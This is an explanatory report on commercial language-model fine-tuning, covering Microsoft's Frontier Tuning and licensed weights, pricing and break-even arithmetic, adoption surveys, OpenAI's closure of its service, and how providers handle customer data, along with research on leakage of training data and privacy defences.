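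The technology site Heise asked Microsoft what learning from users' work meant for data protection, but had received no reply when Riethmüller (2026) reported the launch in *Microsoft's AI Offensive*. Microsoft did say that a tuned model inherits the client's access controls, so only people who could see the underlying data can use it. A model trained on the whole company's personnel files would then be open to very few employees, and a client that wants a widely used agent has to train it on data that many employees can already see.

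At launch, Frontier Tuning was in private preview, and clients could get it only by working with Microsoft's engineers. Early clients included EY, McKinsey, Pearson, Bristol Myers Squibb, Land O'Lakes and the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. EY planned to give a tuned tax agent to 75,000 of its staff. Microsoft promised versions that customers could use on their own in its Copilot Studio and Foundry products. Ashish Chaturvedi of HFS Research told CIO that Frontier Tuning packages a complicated multi-step job as a managed service. Stephanie Walter of HyperFRAME Research warned that customers would struggle to choose among Microsoft's many overlapping products. She advised keeping Frontier Tuning for valuable tasks where documents and prompts aren't enough.

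A month later Microsoft put its client engineers into a unit called Microsoft Frontier Company. According to Fortune (2026), it has $2.5 billion and 6,000 engineers and industry experts who work directly with customers. But Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that the unit looks like a reorganization of existing consulting groups, that the 6,000 include salespeople, and that it isn't clear whether the money is new. Amazon had announced a similar $1 billion effort days earlier.

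Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, are building a medical model together from the clinic's expertise and patient data with identifying details removed. Mayo Clinic will own the model and use it first. Once the two have validated it, Microsoft will offer it to other organizations through Azure.

### Client results and their comparisons

Most of the evidence for Frontier Tuning comes from Microsoft and the clients it features. The November results come from Microsoft AI's page about the service, and the June results come from the launch posts and Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026).

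| Client | Task | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T (November) | Standard analysis of its 5G network | Better on held-out tests, 50 times cheaper | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Woven by Toyota (November) | Fixing code that breaks MISRA, a safety standard for car software | 44% of fixes ready to merge, at less than a tenth of the cost | General models, only on cases where their fixes needed human rework |
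| Alaska Airlines (November) | Classifying aircraft reports | 91% accuracy, at "a fraction of the cost" | GPT-6.1 Sol, score not given |
| Optimizely (November) | Writing code for A/B tests, which show users two versions of a page | 83.6 on a test called Mark-Bench, at about 1/15 of the cost per successful result | 66.1 for the same model before tuning; GPT-6.1 Sol, score not given |
| McKinsey (June) | Its own consulting tasks | Highest win rate, at a tenth of the cost | GPT-5.5 and other models |
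| Microsoft (June) | Agent tasks in Excel | About equal, up to 10 times more efficient | GPT-5.4 |
| Microsoft (June) | Personnel requests | 87% of tasks completed | 13% earlier; Microsoft doesn't describe the earlier system |

Optimizely's result is the most informative because it includes the same model's score before tuning, and the 17.5-point rise is large. Cost per successful result is also a useful measure for buyers, since a cheap model that fails often can be expensive to use.

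AT&T's claim that its model is 50 times cheaper combines the savings from tuning with the savings from using a small model. Its engineers tuned MAI Code 2 Flash, a small and fast model, and compared it with GPT-6.1 Sol, so much of the saving would have come from the choice of a small model. Microsoft AI says in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) that Code 2 Flash without tuning matches GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, at 65% of the price. By that figure, Luna costs only about one and a half times as much as Code 2 Flash. If Luna with a good prompt can analyze AT&T's network nearly as well as the tuned model, tuning saved far less than the 50-fold figure suggests. AT&T may have tried this, but Microsoft doesn't publish the result.

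Toyota's 44% figure covers only the fixes that the general models got wrong. Suppose those models get 80 of 100 fixes right. The tuned model gets 44% of the other 20 right, or about nine. It is better overall only if it also gets at least 72 of the first 80 right, and Microsoft doesn't report how it does on those. Woven by Toyota, the carmaker's software company, could still gain by sending only the failed cases to the tuned model, provided a person or program can easily identify them.

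The significance of Alaska Airlines' 91% score depends on the number of categories and how common each one is. If 85% of reports fell into one category, a program that always picked that category would score 85%.

The efficiency figure for Excel is a projection. According to a footnote to the keynote, Microsoft AI estimated output tokens per dollar from public prices and scaled its own prices by model size. The estimate doesn't measure the cost of completing a spreadsheet task, so it would miss any extra tokens the tuned model uses.

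These accounts leave out failed projects, don't report how many clients renewed, and don't follow a custom model over time. In June, Microsoft compared McKinsey's model with GPT-5.5. By November, it was comparing new clients' models with GPT-6.1 Sol and had released the MAI Code 2 models as new starting points. It did not publish a second test of McKinsey's model, so outsiders can't tell whether that model is still ahead or whether McKinsey had to repeat the work. A client should budget for at least one more round of tuning and keep its tests and environment in a form that works with a newer starting model.

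Microsoft has also sold the MAI models to businesses by describing their training data as "clean and commercially licensed", which matters to clients worried about copyright claims. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* reports that the technical paper lists Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, among the sources. Microsoft probably relies on the American doctrine of fair use for this, as other AI companies do, so clients who chose MAI to avoid that legal question still face it.

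### MAI Licensed Weights

In November 2026 Microsoft announced another option, MAI Licensed Weights. A company can license the weights of an MAI model but may run them only in Azure, according to Dobler (2026) in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*. Maldonado (2026) writes in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* that the model runs in the client's own part of Azure and that Microsoft does not publish the weights. At first the licence is available only through projects with Microsoft Frontier Company, and Microsoft AI tells interested customers to contact their account team. Microsoft AI's page gives no price or licence text.

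The arrangement falls between a closed model and an open-weight one. The client apparently controls a particular copy but can't move it to another cloud or to its own premises.

How much control the client gets depends on whether its engineers can read the weight files, which the announcements don't specify. If they can, they could use any training method, including ones Microsoft doesn't offer, and Microsoft would have to rely on the contract and its control of Azure to stop copies from leaving. Microsoft would also find it harder to check what the client trains the model to do. If Microsoft keeps the files locked inside a managed service, the licence is closer to a private deployment of a fine-tuned model, and the client gets less than the term "licensed weights" suggests.

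Microsoft had already slightly loosened its control of the MAI models in June, when it made them available through outside hosting companies such as Fireworks and Baseten and said developers would be able to tune the weights themselves. The licence goes further because the copy sits in the client's own account.

The licence might also let clients keep using a model after the provider retires it, since a client with its own copy could in principle run it for years. That works only if the licence outlasts Microsoft's support for the model and the client can still rent suitable machines. A client should therefore get the licence's end date in writing, along with what happens to its tuned version if it stops paying.

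The Azure restriction also makes commercial sense for Microsoft. When Microsoft publicly defended open-weight models, The Decoder argued that a wider choice of models on Azure gives customers fewer reasons to use a rival's platform. A client with licensed weights could tune its model freely but would still have to pay Microsoft for every hour the model runs. If Azure's prices rose, the client would have to pay them or start again with a model it can move to another platform.

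## What fine-tuning costs, when it pays and who uses it

Developers negotiate the price of custom models privately, but self-serve providers publish their rates, so their customers can estimate in advance whether fine-tuning will save money. The savings depend mostly on how many requests a customer sends and which untuned model it would otherwise use.

### What the customer pays for

For a small job, training is often the cheapest part. OpenAI charges for supervised and preference fine-tuning by the token, and it counts the tokens again for each pass through the training file, called an epoch. Suppose the company that sorts support tickets also wants a model to write the replies, and has 500 good replies to train on. If each example is 700 tokens long, including the ticket, three epochs come to 1.05 million tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed a price of $5 per million tokens for GPT-4.1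 mini on 23 November 2026, so the run would cost $5.25.

Reinforcement fine-tuning costs far more because OpenAI charges for machine time. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, the customer pays $100 for each hour of o4-mini training, which includes generating answers, waiting for scores and updating the weights. If another OpenAI model does the scoring, the customer also pays for that model's tokens. Using a slow model as the grader therefore adds both token charges and training hours, and a reasoning model may take ten times as long as an ordinary one to return a score. In the guide's example, a six-hour job includes four hours of billable training and costs $400. OpenAI doesn't charge for queuing or for safety checks on the data and the finished model.

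A bad grader can waste all the money spent on a reinforcement fine-tuning job. Until mid-2025, Microsoft's customers could evaluate a job of this kind only after it ended, according to an employee's post, *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Finetuning* (GinaLee, 2025). Microsoft then began showing grades and sample answers at each checkpoint, so customers could stop a job that was going wrong.

A fine-tuned model usually costs more per request as well. These are OpenAI's standard prices per million tokens. The untuned prices for the two older models come from OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini* and *o4-mini*.

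| Model | Training | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned | $5 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, untuned | | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | $25 | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| o4-mini, fine-tuned (July 2026) | $100 per hour | $4.00 | $16.00 |
| o4-mini, untuned | | $1.10 | $4.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna, untuned | | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, untuned | | $2.00 | $10.00 |

The July prices come from an earlier version of OpenAI's *Flagship models*, which also listed use of a fine-tuned o4-mini at half price for customers who shared their data with OpenAI. The November version lists no price for a fine-tuned o4-mini, so OpenAI has probably stopped offering it.

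Microsoft also charges Azure customers an hourly hosting fee for as long as a fine-tuned model stays deployed, even if nobody uses it. The fee was $1.70 an hour in Microsoft's July 2024 announcement, or $40.80 a day and nearly $15,000 a year. In *Hosting Costs*, a question on Microsoft's forum, Truong-Jones (2025) asked how to pause the charge while the model was idle. Microsoft deletes a deployment after 15 idle days, so a forgotten one costs about $600 at that rate. For testing, Microsoft offers a Developer Tier, which runs a fine-tuned model for 24 hours without the hourly fee.

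Developers can easily overspend while experimenting. *Fine Tuning Azure AI Foundry Practical Lessons* (blog.bjdean.id.au, 2025) describes using up a $200 trial credit in two to three days on a couple of training rounds and some failed experiments. Azure's cost estimates lagged by 24 to 48 hours, too slow to give a warning during such a short test. Microsoft acknowledges that Azure OpenAI has no hard spending limit, so a budget alert doesn't stop the charges.

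Staff time will probably cost more than everything else in a small project. Spending six minutes checking each of the 500 replies would take 50 hours, or $2,500 at $50 an hour. Another 30 hours of testing would add $1,500. The company has to repeat some of this work whenever the provider retires the starting model, because it must train and test a replacement. After OpenAI announced that it was closing its fine-tuning platform, one customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026) asked whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted.

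### When it pays

Fine-tuning saves money if a small fine-tuned model can replace a larger one that needs a long prompt. The number of requests it takes to recover the outlay is:

break-even requests = fixed cost ÷ saving per request

The fixed cost should include only work that prompting wouldn't have required. Suppose the ticket company currently uses GPT-6.1 Sol. Each request contains 1,500 tokens of instructions and sample replies plus a 500-token ticket, and the model writes a 200-token reply. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would need only the ticket:

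- GPT-6.1 Sol: 2,000 × $2 per million + 200 × $10 per million = $0.00600
- Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini: 500 × $0.80 per million + 200 × $3.20 per million = $0.00104

The company saves $0.00496 per reply. The fixed cost is $4,000 of staff time plus about $16 for three training runs, so the company breaks even after about 810,000 replies.

In 2024 Microsoft charged an hourly hosting fee for a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini instead of a large markup on tokens. Input cost $0.165 per million tokens, close to OpenAI's price of $0.15 for the untuned model. If GPT-4.1 mini were priced this way, with tokens at the untuned price, each reply would cost $0.00052 and save $0.00548 before the hosting fee. The company would need about 7,400 replies a day to cover the fee of $40.80 a day.

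One forced retraining a year would add $2,016, or $5.52 a day. The company can reuse its examples, but it has to repeat the 30 hours of testing, spend perhaps 10 hours correcting examples, and pay for three more runs.

| Time to break even | 1,000 replies a day | 30,000 replies a day |
|---|---|---|
| No hosting fee | 810 days | 27 days |
| Hosting fee | Never; loses $35 a day | 32 days |
| No hosting fee, yearly retraining | Never; loses $0.56 a day | 28 days |
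| Hosting fee, yearly retraining | Never; loses $41 a day | 34 days |

At 30,000 replies a day, neither the fee nor the cost of retraining matters much. At 1,000 a day, the company saves $1,810 a year on tokens and spends $2,016 on retraining, so it never recovers its initial cost.

The starting model's shutdown date can matter more than either. If the company's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had gone live at OpenAI on 5 December 2026, it would have had 40 days until the shutdown. Even at 30,000 replies a day, it would have saved $5,952 in that time, or less than $2,000 after the fixed cost.

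Microsoft's hosting fee suits only very busy customers. In 2024 Microsoft calculated that, for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo handling more than roughly 700,000 tokens an hour, a fixed fee was cheaper than a surcharge on every token. With the prices in this example, the fixed fee becomes cheaper at about 3,300 replies, or 2.3 million tokens, an hour.

Caching can also make prompting cheaper than it is in the example. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens for input that GPT-6.1 Sol has recently processed and cached. If the 1,500 tokens of instructions come from the cache, a reply from Sol costs about $0.00315, and the break-even point rises to 1.9 million replies. However, the example leaves out any reasoning tokens that Sol writes before it answers, and counting them would make fine-tuning look better.

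GPT-6 Luna costs $0.0003 per reply with the full 2,000-token prompt and no caching, less than a third as much as the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. Compared with using Luna, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would never pay for itself, however many requests the company sends. The company should test Luna with a good prompt first, and consider fine-tuning only if Luna's replies aren't good enough.

Sometimes prompting isn't good enough, or is too slow. C3 AI, which sells AI software to businesses, has its own system for writing applications that public training data doesn't cover. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that retrieval alone passed 11% of C3 AI's internal coding tests. Running leading models as agents with tools raised this to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. A company in that position may reasonably pay to train a model even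 if doing so saves nothing on tokens.

### Who uses it

Most teams that build on language models don't fine-tune them, though surveys differ on how many do. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 paper, examined 86 agents that organizations were running or piloting. For 70% of them, the team used an off-the-shelf model without tuning its weights.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, which surveyed about 1,300 professionals according to KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview*, concluded that fine-tuning "has not been widely adopted". BestHub's *What Enterprises Are Learning from the State of Agent Engineering Report* reports that 57% rely on prompts and retrieval instead. LangChain makes software for building agents around other companies' models, so it benefits when companies put their effort into the software around a model, but its result is in line with the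 others.

The highest direct figure for fine-tuning is 41%, from a 2025 survey of AI engineers by Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm that invests in technical start-ups. In the same survey, 70% were using retrieval. DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs courses for data and machine-learning engineers, found 29% fine-tuning and 71% using retrieval in its 2025–26 survey. Neither group represents businesses in general, because engineers who answer such surveys are likely to experiment more than the average company. A person who has tuned one model for a side project may also count the same as a team with a tuned model in its main product.

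Teams that generate artificial data mostly use it for testing. In the *AI Builders Survey 2025*, a venture investor's survey of 375 people building AI products, 65% used such data to create tests and 24% used it for fine-tuning.

Large companies seem to be moving away from fine-tuning. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. They found that these companies had turned to better prompts and to sending different tasks to different models, while start-ups often used fine-tuned open-weight models. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Their sample wasn't random, and they give no percentage for fine-tuning.

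The headline figures in these surveys combine closed and open-weight models, so the share of companies using a closed service must be lower than the totals. Providers' numbers are vague. OpenAI said in April 2024 that thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service. With that many models per organization, most were presumably experiments. In February 2026 davevoutila wrote that "hundreds of customers" had sent trillions of tokens through fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Azure. At Microsoft's 2024 price, a trillion input tokens for GPT-4o mini would bring in only $165,000, before output and hosting charges.

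The known uses are mostly narrow tasks that a company repeats many times. Decagon fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on Azure for customer-service agents, and Microsoft reported better accuracy and much faster responses. According to Microsoft, the property company CoStar tuned a small open-weight Mistral model to handle home searches on its website, Homes.com, because it had many searches to answer quickly.

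Law, insurance and marketing companies have also trained their own models, mostly from open-weight ones. Forrester's *The market is finally making fine-tuned models happen* lists Thomson Reuters and Harvey in law, Travelers in insurance underwriting, and Optimizely in marketing. Forrester, which sells research and advice to technology buyers, expects the practice to spread but describes the release of such models as "a relative trickle" across most enterprises.

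### Why OpenAI closed its service

OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because customers need fine-tuning less than they used to. In an email to developers, it wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). It also said it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning.

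By November 2026, GPT-6 Luna cost a quarter as much per input token as an untuned GPT-4.1 mini, although a forum customer had complained after the announcement that OpenAI's new models had brought "huge hikes" in price that year. At least for small tasks, most customers of a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini can now send a much longer prompt to Luna for less money.

OpenAI hasn't published evidence that its newer models follow instructions better on tasks for which customers previously fine-tuned models. The improvement is plausible because the newer models are much stronger generally, but one customer could not get GPT-5 nano to classify texts correctly.

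The surveys support the claim that few customers need fine-tuning, but OpenAI's own choices probably reduced demand. It never opened GPT-5 or any later model to self-serve training, so anyone wanting the best results had a reason to leave the fine-tuning service. OpenAI also didn't make GPT-5 nano tunable, which could have tested demand.

Others think the cost of running the service mattered. A forum customer guessed that OpenAI would bring fine-tuning back once it had computing power to spare, but nobody has shown that a shortage was the reason. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs twice as much to use as the ordinary model, and a fine-tuned o4-mini cost about 3.6 times as much as the ordinary o4-mini. Those prices are consistent with a shortage, but OpenAI may have charged what customers would pay. A provider must also keep old models running for customers who depend on tuned versions of them.

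Rinat Abdullin, founder of the AI consultancy BitGN, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is "too expensive, risky and time consuming" for both providers and users. Safety work may be part of that burden. In the billing guide's six-hour example, OpenAI spends 20 minutes on safety checks of the data and 30 minutes on safety tests of the trained model, and charges for neither. OpenAI would also have had to keep those checks effective as its models became more capable. However, the quoted email doesn't mention safety, and there is no public evidence that safety costs drove the decision.

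Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, argues that users have split into two groups. A few companies, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever with their own specialists and machines. Most engineers instead improve the prompts, tools and tests around a model. This account fits the surveys better than the idea that fine-tuning is dying. It also suggests that OpenAI's service was in a difficult position because it was too limited for the specialists and unnecessary for many of the rest. Arize and Tessl, which published Sawers's article, both sell products for the second group.

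### Services that train open-weight models

Thinking Machines Lab drew the opposite conclusion from the same small market. In its view, few companies customized models because no training service was flexible, reliable, fast and cheap enough. Its answer was Tinker, which it launched in October 2025 and opened to everyone that December, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Tinker runs the machines and stores the results, while the customer's own program controls the training through four functions:

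- `sample` makes the current model write an answer.
- `forward_backward` runs examples through the model and works out how each adapter weight should change.
- `optim_step` applies the change.
- `save_state` stores the result, so that training can resume from there.

Supervised fine-tuning needs only the last three. For reinforcement fine-tuning, the ticket company's program might look like this in outline:

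```
repeat for each batch of tickets:
    replies = sample(tickets)
    scores = our_grader(tickets, replies)
    forward_backward(replies, scores)
    optim_step()
save_state()
```

The company runs the grader on its own computer and can also compute the loss there, using any formula. It could add a penalty for long replies, switch from training on examples to training on scores halfway through, or try a newly published method. But somebody at the company has to write the program and diagnose failed runs. Thinking Machines Lab publishes ready-made recipes to make this easier.

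Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, as of 13 November 2026, lists training for Inkling 2 Small, one of the lab's own open-weight models, at $1.50 per million tokens. The ticket company's run would cost $1.58. If the model answers without reasoning first, each reply would cost $0.00035 with no hosting fee, a third of the price of a reply from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. Luna with the long prompt would still be slightly cheaper, so the case for tuning again depends on quality. The lab's service for running finished models was still in beta, with a waiting list for production use.

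Models are retired here too, sometimes sooner. Tinker retired 19 models on 12 June 2026, including all its Llama models. Two were vision models that SiliconANGLE had reported as new exactly six months earlier. Customers can still download the original open-weight model and continue on other machines or with another service, which customers of a retired GPT model cannot do.

Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a similar service, where the customer writes the training loop and Together runs the hardware. Thinking Machines Lab reports that business customers have trained models that beat leading general models at the customers' own tasks, including financial judgment and hardware design. Thinking Machines Lab sells the service, and successful customers are the most likely to publish results.

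Simple tuning isn't always enough. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and fairly simple adapter training, which improved performance on the target tasks but weakened other abilities. The company now continues pretraining an open-weight model on its own data, then takes it through several further stages. Few companies have the staff or data to do that. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reported in August that open-weight models were still "far from the norm" in large businesses, though more popular in heavily regulated industries. Several executives told Kulp they were experimenting with them, mainly to cut their AI bills.

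Microsoft is betting on the same demand with models it controls. Its clients report that small tuned models match or beat larger ones at a fraction of the cost, but most don't compare them with a cheap untuned model. The small tuned models also have limits. AT&T says in Microsoft AI's *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own* that it uses its tuned Code 2 Flash for standard network analysis and the larger Code 2 for more complex work.

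Microsoft's security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, shows how much a cheap specialist can depend on a bigger model. According to *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* (Kobsik, 2026), Suleyman said that it beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on the security test CyberGym, at half the cost. But the result came from a system that combines several models and sends the hardest tasks to OpenAI's reasoning models.

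## What happens to customer data and who owns the fine-tuned model

The ticket company's 500 replies contain its customers' names, orders and complaints. Once the company trains a model on them, that information can remain in the uploaded file, the provider's logs, the checkpoints and the finished model's weights. The company can delete the file, but it can't remove one customer's details from the weights.

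### From upload to deletion

By default, none of the four main providers trains its own models on customers' fine-tuning data. OpenAI has applied this default to all API data since 1 March 2023, and it can use fine-tuning data only if an account owner turns on sharing. Microsoft says OpenAI does not receive the data that Azure customers use to tune OpenAI's models. Google needs the customer's permission or instruction to train on the data, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Amazon uses the data only for the customer's own fine-tuning job, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom models*.

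A provider that promises not to train on customer data may still store it, and the four providers differ in where they keep it and for how long. OpenAI keeps the training file on its own servers until the customer deletes it or it reaches an expiry date the customer set. Microsoft keeps it in the customer's Azure resource until the customer deletes it. Google and Amazon read the file from a storage bucket that the customer controls. Amazon says Bedrock keeps no training or validation data after the job ends.

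OpenAI won't necessarily delete old training files when it closes fine-tuning, because its policy is to keep them until the customer deletes them. Departing customers should save a copy and then delete the files themselves.

Some companies negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI still stores training files and fine-tuning jobs for customers with such an agreement, so if a bank arranged zero retention for its chatbot, that agreement doesn't cover the training files it uploads. According to an older OpenAI list, customers may use health data in fine-tuning after signing a healthcare addendum, even though OpenAI retains the data.

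Microsoft's nearest equivalent, modified abuse monitoring, stops it from storing prompts and answers for human review but doesn't affect uploaded files. Google Cloud's instructions for reaching zero retention cover caches, logs and search queries but not tuning data.

Providers also check requests to the finished model for signs of abuse. Microsoft's software may pass flagged prompts and answers to authorized employees, who must be in the European Economic Area if the deployment is European. When Microsoft tests a fine-tuned model for safety, it logs only whether the customer may deploy it. Google Cloud may log suspicious prompts for up to 30 days, according to a July 2025 copy of its policy. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes automated abuse detection without human access.

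OpenAI keeps its abuse logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. In 2025, for example, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

The cheaper ways to train can also move data abroad. Microsoft keeps data in the customer's chosen region for Standard training, but for Global training it copies the data and weights to wherever it runs the job. It doesn't guarantee a location for the discounted Developer tier. Google stores a custom model's weights in the chosen location, but a customer that serves the model through the global endpoint can't control where Google processes requests, according to Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed*. OpenAI lets approved customers store data in regions such as Japan or the United Kingdom, but may still process it elsewhere. Its list of models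 for regional fine-tuning leaves out o4-mini, the only model it opened to self-serve reinforcement fine-tuning.

| Provider (date of terms) | Training file | Region | Customer's own encryption key |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | On OpenAI's servers until deleted | Choice of storage region; outside the US, only with approval | Yes, except for training on images |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | In the customer's Azure resource until deleted | Guaranteed only with Standard training | Yes, though some preview features may lack it |
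| Google (July to September 2026) | In the customer's own storage bucket | Customer picks the region for the job | Yes |
| Amazon (September 2026) | In the customer's own storage bucket; Bedrock keeps no copy after the job | Nova training only in N. Virginia | Yes |

A customer-held encryption key protects stored data against theft and lets the customer cut off the provider's access. If a Bedrock customer withdraws Amazon's access to the key, for example, Amazon can no longer open the custom model. The key does not hide the data from the provider during training, because the provider's machines must decrypt it then.

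To delete everything at Microsoft, a customer must delete the deployment first, then the model, and the training and validation files separately. Microsoft automatically removes idle deployments but leaves the model in place, so a model trained on personal data can outlast the project by years. Deletion may be harder at Google. *About supervised fine tuning for Gemini models*, a January 2026 copy of Google's documentation, lists as a known issue that customers can't delete a tuned Gemini model from the registry, although Google said in 2023 that customers could delete their adapters at any time. Anyone planning to tune Gemini on personal data should first check whether Google has fixed this.

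### Separate copies and shared models

Amazon and Google have described different ways of isolating customers from one another. AWS gave each Claude 3 Haiku customer its own copy of the model. In Google Cloud's 2023 design, customers share one frozen model, and each has an adapter trained in a separate project.

A shared frozen model keeps one customer's training out of another's answers as well as a separate copy does. All the learning goes into the adapter, so the ticket company's job doesn't change the shared weights. The remaining danger is a software fault in which a server attaches the wrong adapter to a request and lets one company query another's model. A separate copy avoids that fault, but it still relies on the provider's access controls to send each request to the right copy.

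Neither design shuts out the provider itself. AWS stores and manages the models its customers customize, although it keeps outside developers such as Anthropic out of the accounts where those developers' models run. Google's staff needed a valid business reason, such as debugging, to enter a customer's training project, and Google logged each request.

Neither design separates the customer's own users from one another. Suppose the ticket company handles support for 20 client firms and trains one model on all their tickets. Staff at any firm who can query the model are using weights trained partly on the other 19 firms' tickets. To keep the clients' data separate, the company would have to train 20 models, each on far fewer examples.

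### What the customer owns

Providers tend to promise customers exclusive use of the models they fine-tune, which is less than ownership. OpenAI's privacy page, as a customer quotes it in the forum thread *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?*, calls these models "for your use alone". Microsoft makes a similar promise. Under Google's 2024 terms, reproduced in *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, Google claims no ownership of a customer's adapter for another developer's model, apart from any Google intellectual property already in it. For Google's own models, the customer has "sole access to use" the tuned version.

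The customer can keep other companies from using its fine-tuned model and can usually delete it, but can't move it out of the provider's cloud. Microsoft lets customers copy checkpoints between Azure subscriptions, and Amazon lets them copy custom models within Bedrock, but in both cases the model stays in that company's cloud. The customer also can't keep the model running once the provider shuts it down.

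The EU Data Act probably does little to help customers move a fine-tuned Gemini model to another provider. The act gives cloud customers a right to move their data, and under a June 2026 copy of Google Cloud's terms, European customers get 30 days to migrate, with possible extensions and no switching charge. But the terms exclude anything protected by Google's intellectual property or trade secrets. Google would probably place a Gemini adapter in that category, since it computed the adapter using Gemini's secret weights. Even if a customer could export the adapter, it would be of little use because no other company can run Gemini.

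An adapter trained on an open-weight model is an ordinary file. The company that trained it on its own machines can copy it, move it to a cheaper host and run it for as long as it has suitable hardware, whatever the original developer does. The model's licence still applies, however. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require users to credit Llama and the very largest technology companies to request separate permission.

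A customer may be unable to download its fine-tuned model even if the base model's weights are open, because the training service sets its own rules. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* stated that customers couldn't download fine-tuned versions of catalog models that Microsoft tuned and hosted on a pay-as-you-go basis. A company that wants to keep its adapter should check for a download option before training. It should also guard the file, since anyone who steals an adapter for a public model can run it and query it as much as they like. A stolen Gemini adapter would be nearly useless because Gemini's weights aren't public.

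Under a closed service, the lasting assets are the training examples, the grader and the tests. Under a 2025 version of the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which covered Google's separate developer service, Google could keep tuning data to retrain the customer's model when the supported models changed. Under those terms, it deleted the data along with the tuned model.

### How training records leak

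AWS warns customers that fine-tuned models "can replay" some of their training data. The loss function makes this likely because it counts every token of an example answer, including tokens nobody could guess.

Suppose one reply contains an eight-digit account number and the model treats each digit as a token. Before training, the model has about a 0.1 chance of getting each digit right, so the chance of producing the whole number is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. If repeated passes raise the probability of each digit to 0.9, the chance becomes 0.9⁸, or 43%. Someone who types the beginning of that reply will then often see the rest.

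The tests by Wu and colleagues also show that a fine-tuned model can reveal information from its training data. After 30 training passes, GPT-4o mini could answer most reworded questions about invented people. If those people had been real customers, anyone with access to the model could have learned about them by asking in ordinary language. Three passes over 500 replies would probably leave much less information in the weights, but the company would have to test the model to find out.

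Researchers have recovered real personal data in this way. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues trained a language model, tiny by later standards, on emails from the energy company Enron and recovered three credit-card and social-security numbers from it. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on court cases, health-care text and emails, and extracted up to ten times as many personal details as earlier attacks had.

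Fine-tuning can also make a model reveal material from the developer's original training data, which the customer never saw. In December 2023 The New York Times reported that researchers at Indiana University had used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo reveal email addresses of the newspaper's staff. 80% of the work addresses it returned were correct. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, found that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce long passages of copyrighted books word for word. A customer with a clean training file can therefore still end up with a model that discloses strangers' details or infringes a copyright. A later section covers who pays if that happens.

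### Defenses and their cost

Removing duplicates is the easiest defense against a model reproducing its training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022) that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A support archive is full of repeats, such as signatures and quoted messages, and removing them has almost no effect on quality. Extra epochs also repeat every record, so a customer with sensitive data has a reason to stop early, even if the model loses some accuracy.

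The next step is to strip out personal data. The ticket company can replace each name and account number with a placeholder, and its software can fill in the real ones when it sends the reply. Placeholders do little harm in a task like this. But if a hospital wants a model to reason about patients, the details that identify them, such as dates and rare diagnoses, may also be the useful ones. Automatic tools also miss some personal data, and Lukas and colleagues concluded that such cleaning reduces leaks but does not eliminate them.

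Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single record can change the result of training:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The "result" can be any set of possible trained models, and δ is a very small number. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about any one record. During training, the software caps the influence of each example on every update and then adds random noise. The noise obscures rare details more than patterns shared by many examples.

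Yu, Naik and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), trained RoBERTa-Large to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 87.8% with differential privacy at an ε of 6.7, and 90.2% without it. The 2.4-point loss is modest, but so is the privacy guarantee, because at that ε one record could in principle make some results about 800 times as likely (e^6.7). Actual leakage is usually far below that limit, though Lukas and colleagues recovered about 3% of personal details from models trained with differential privacy.

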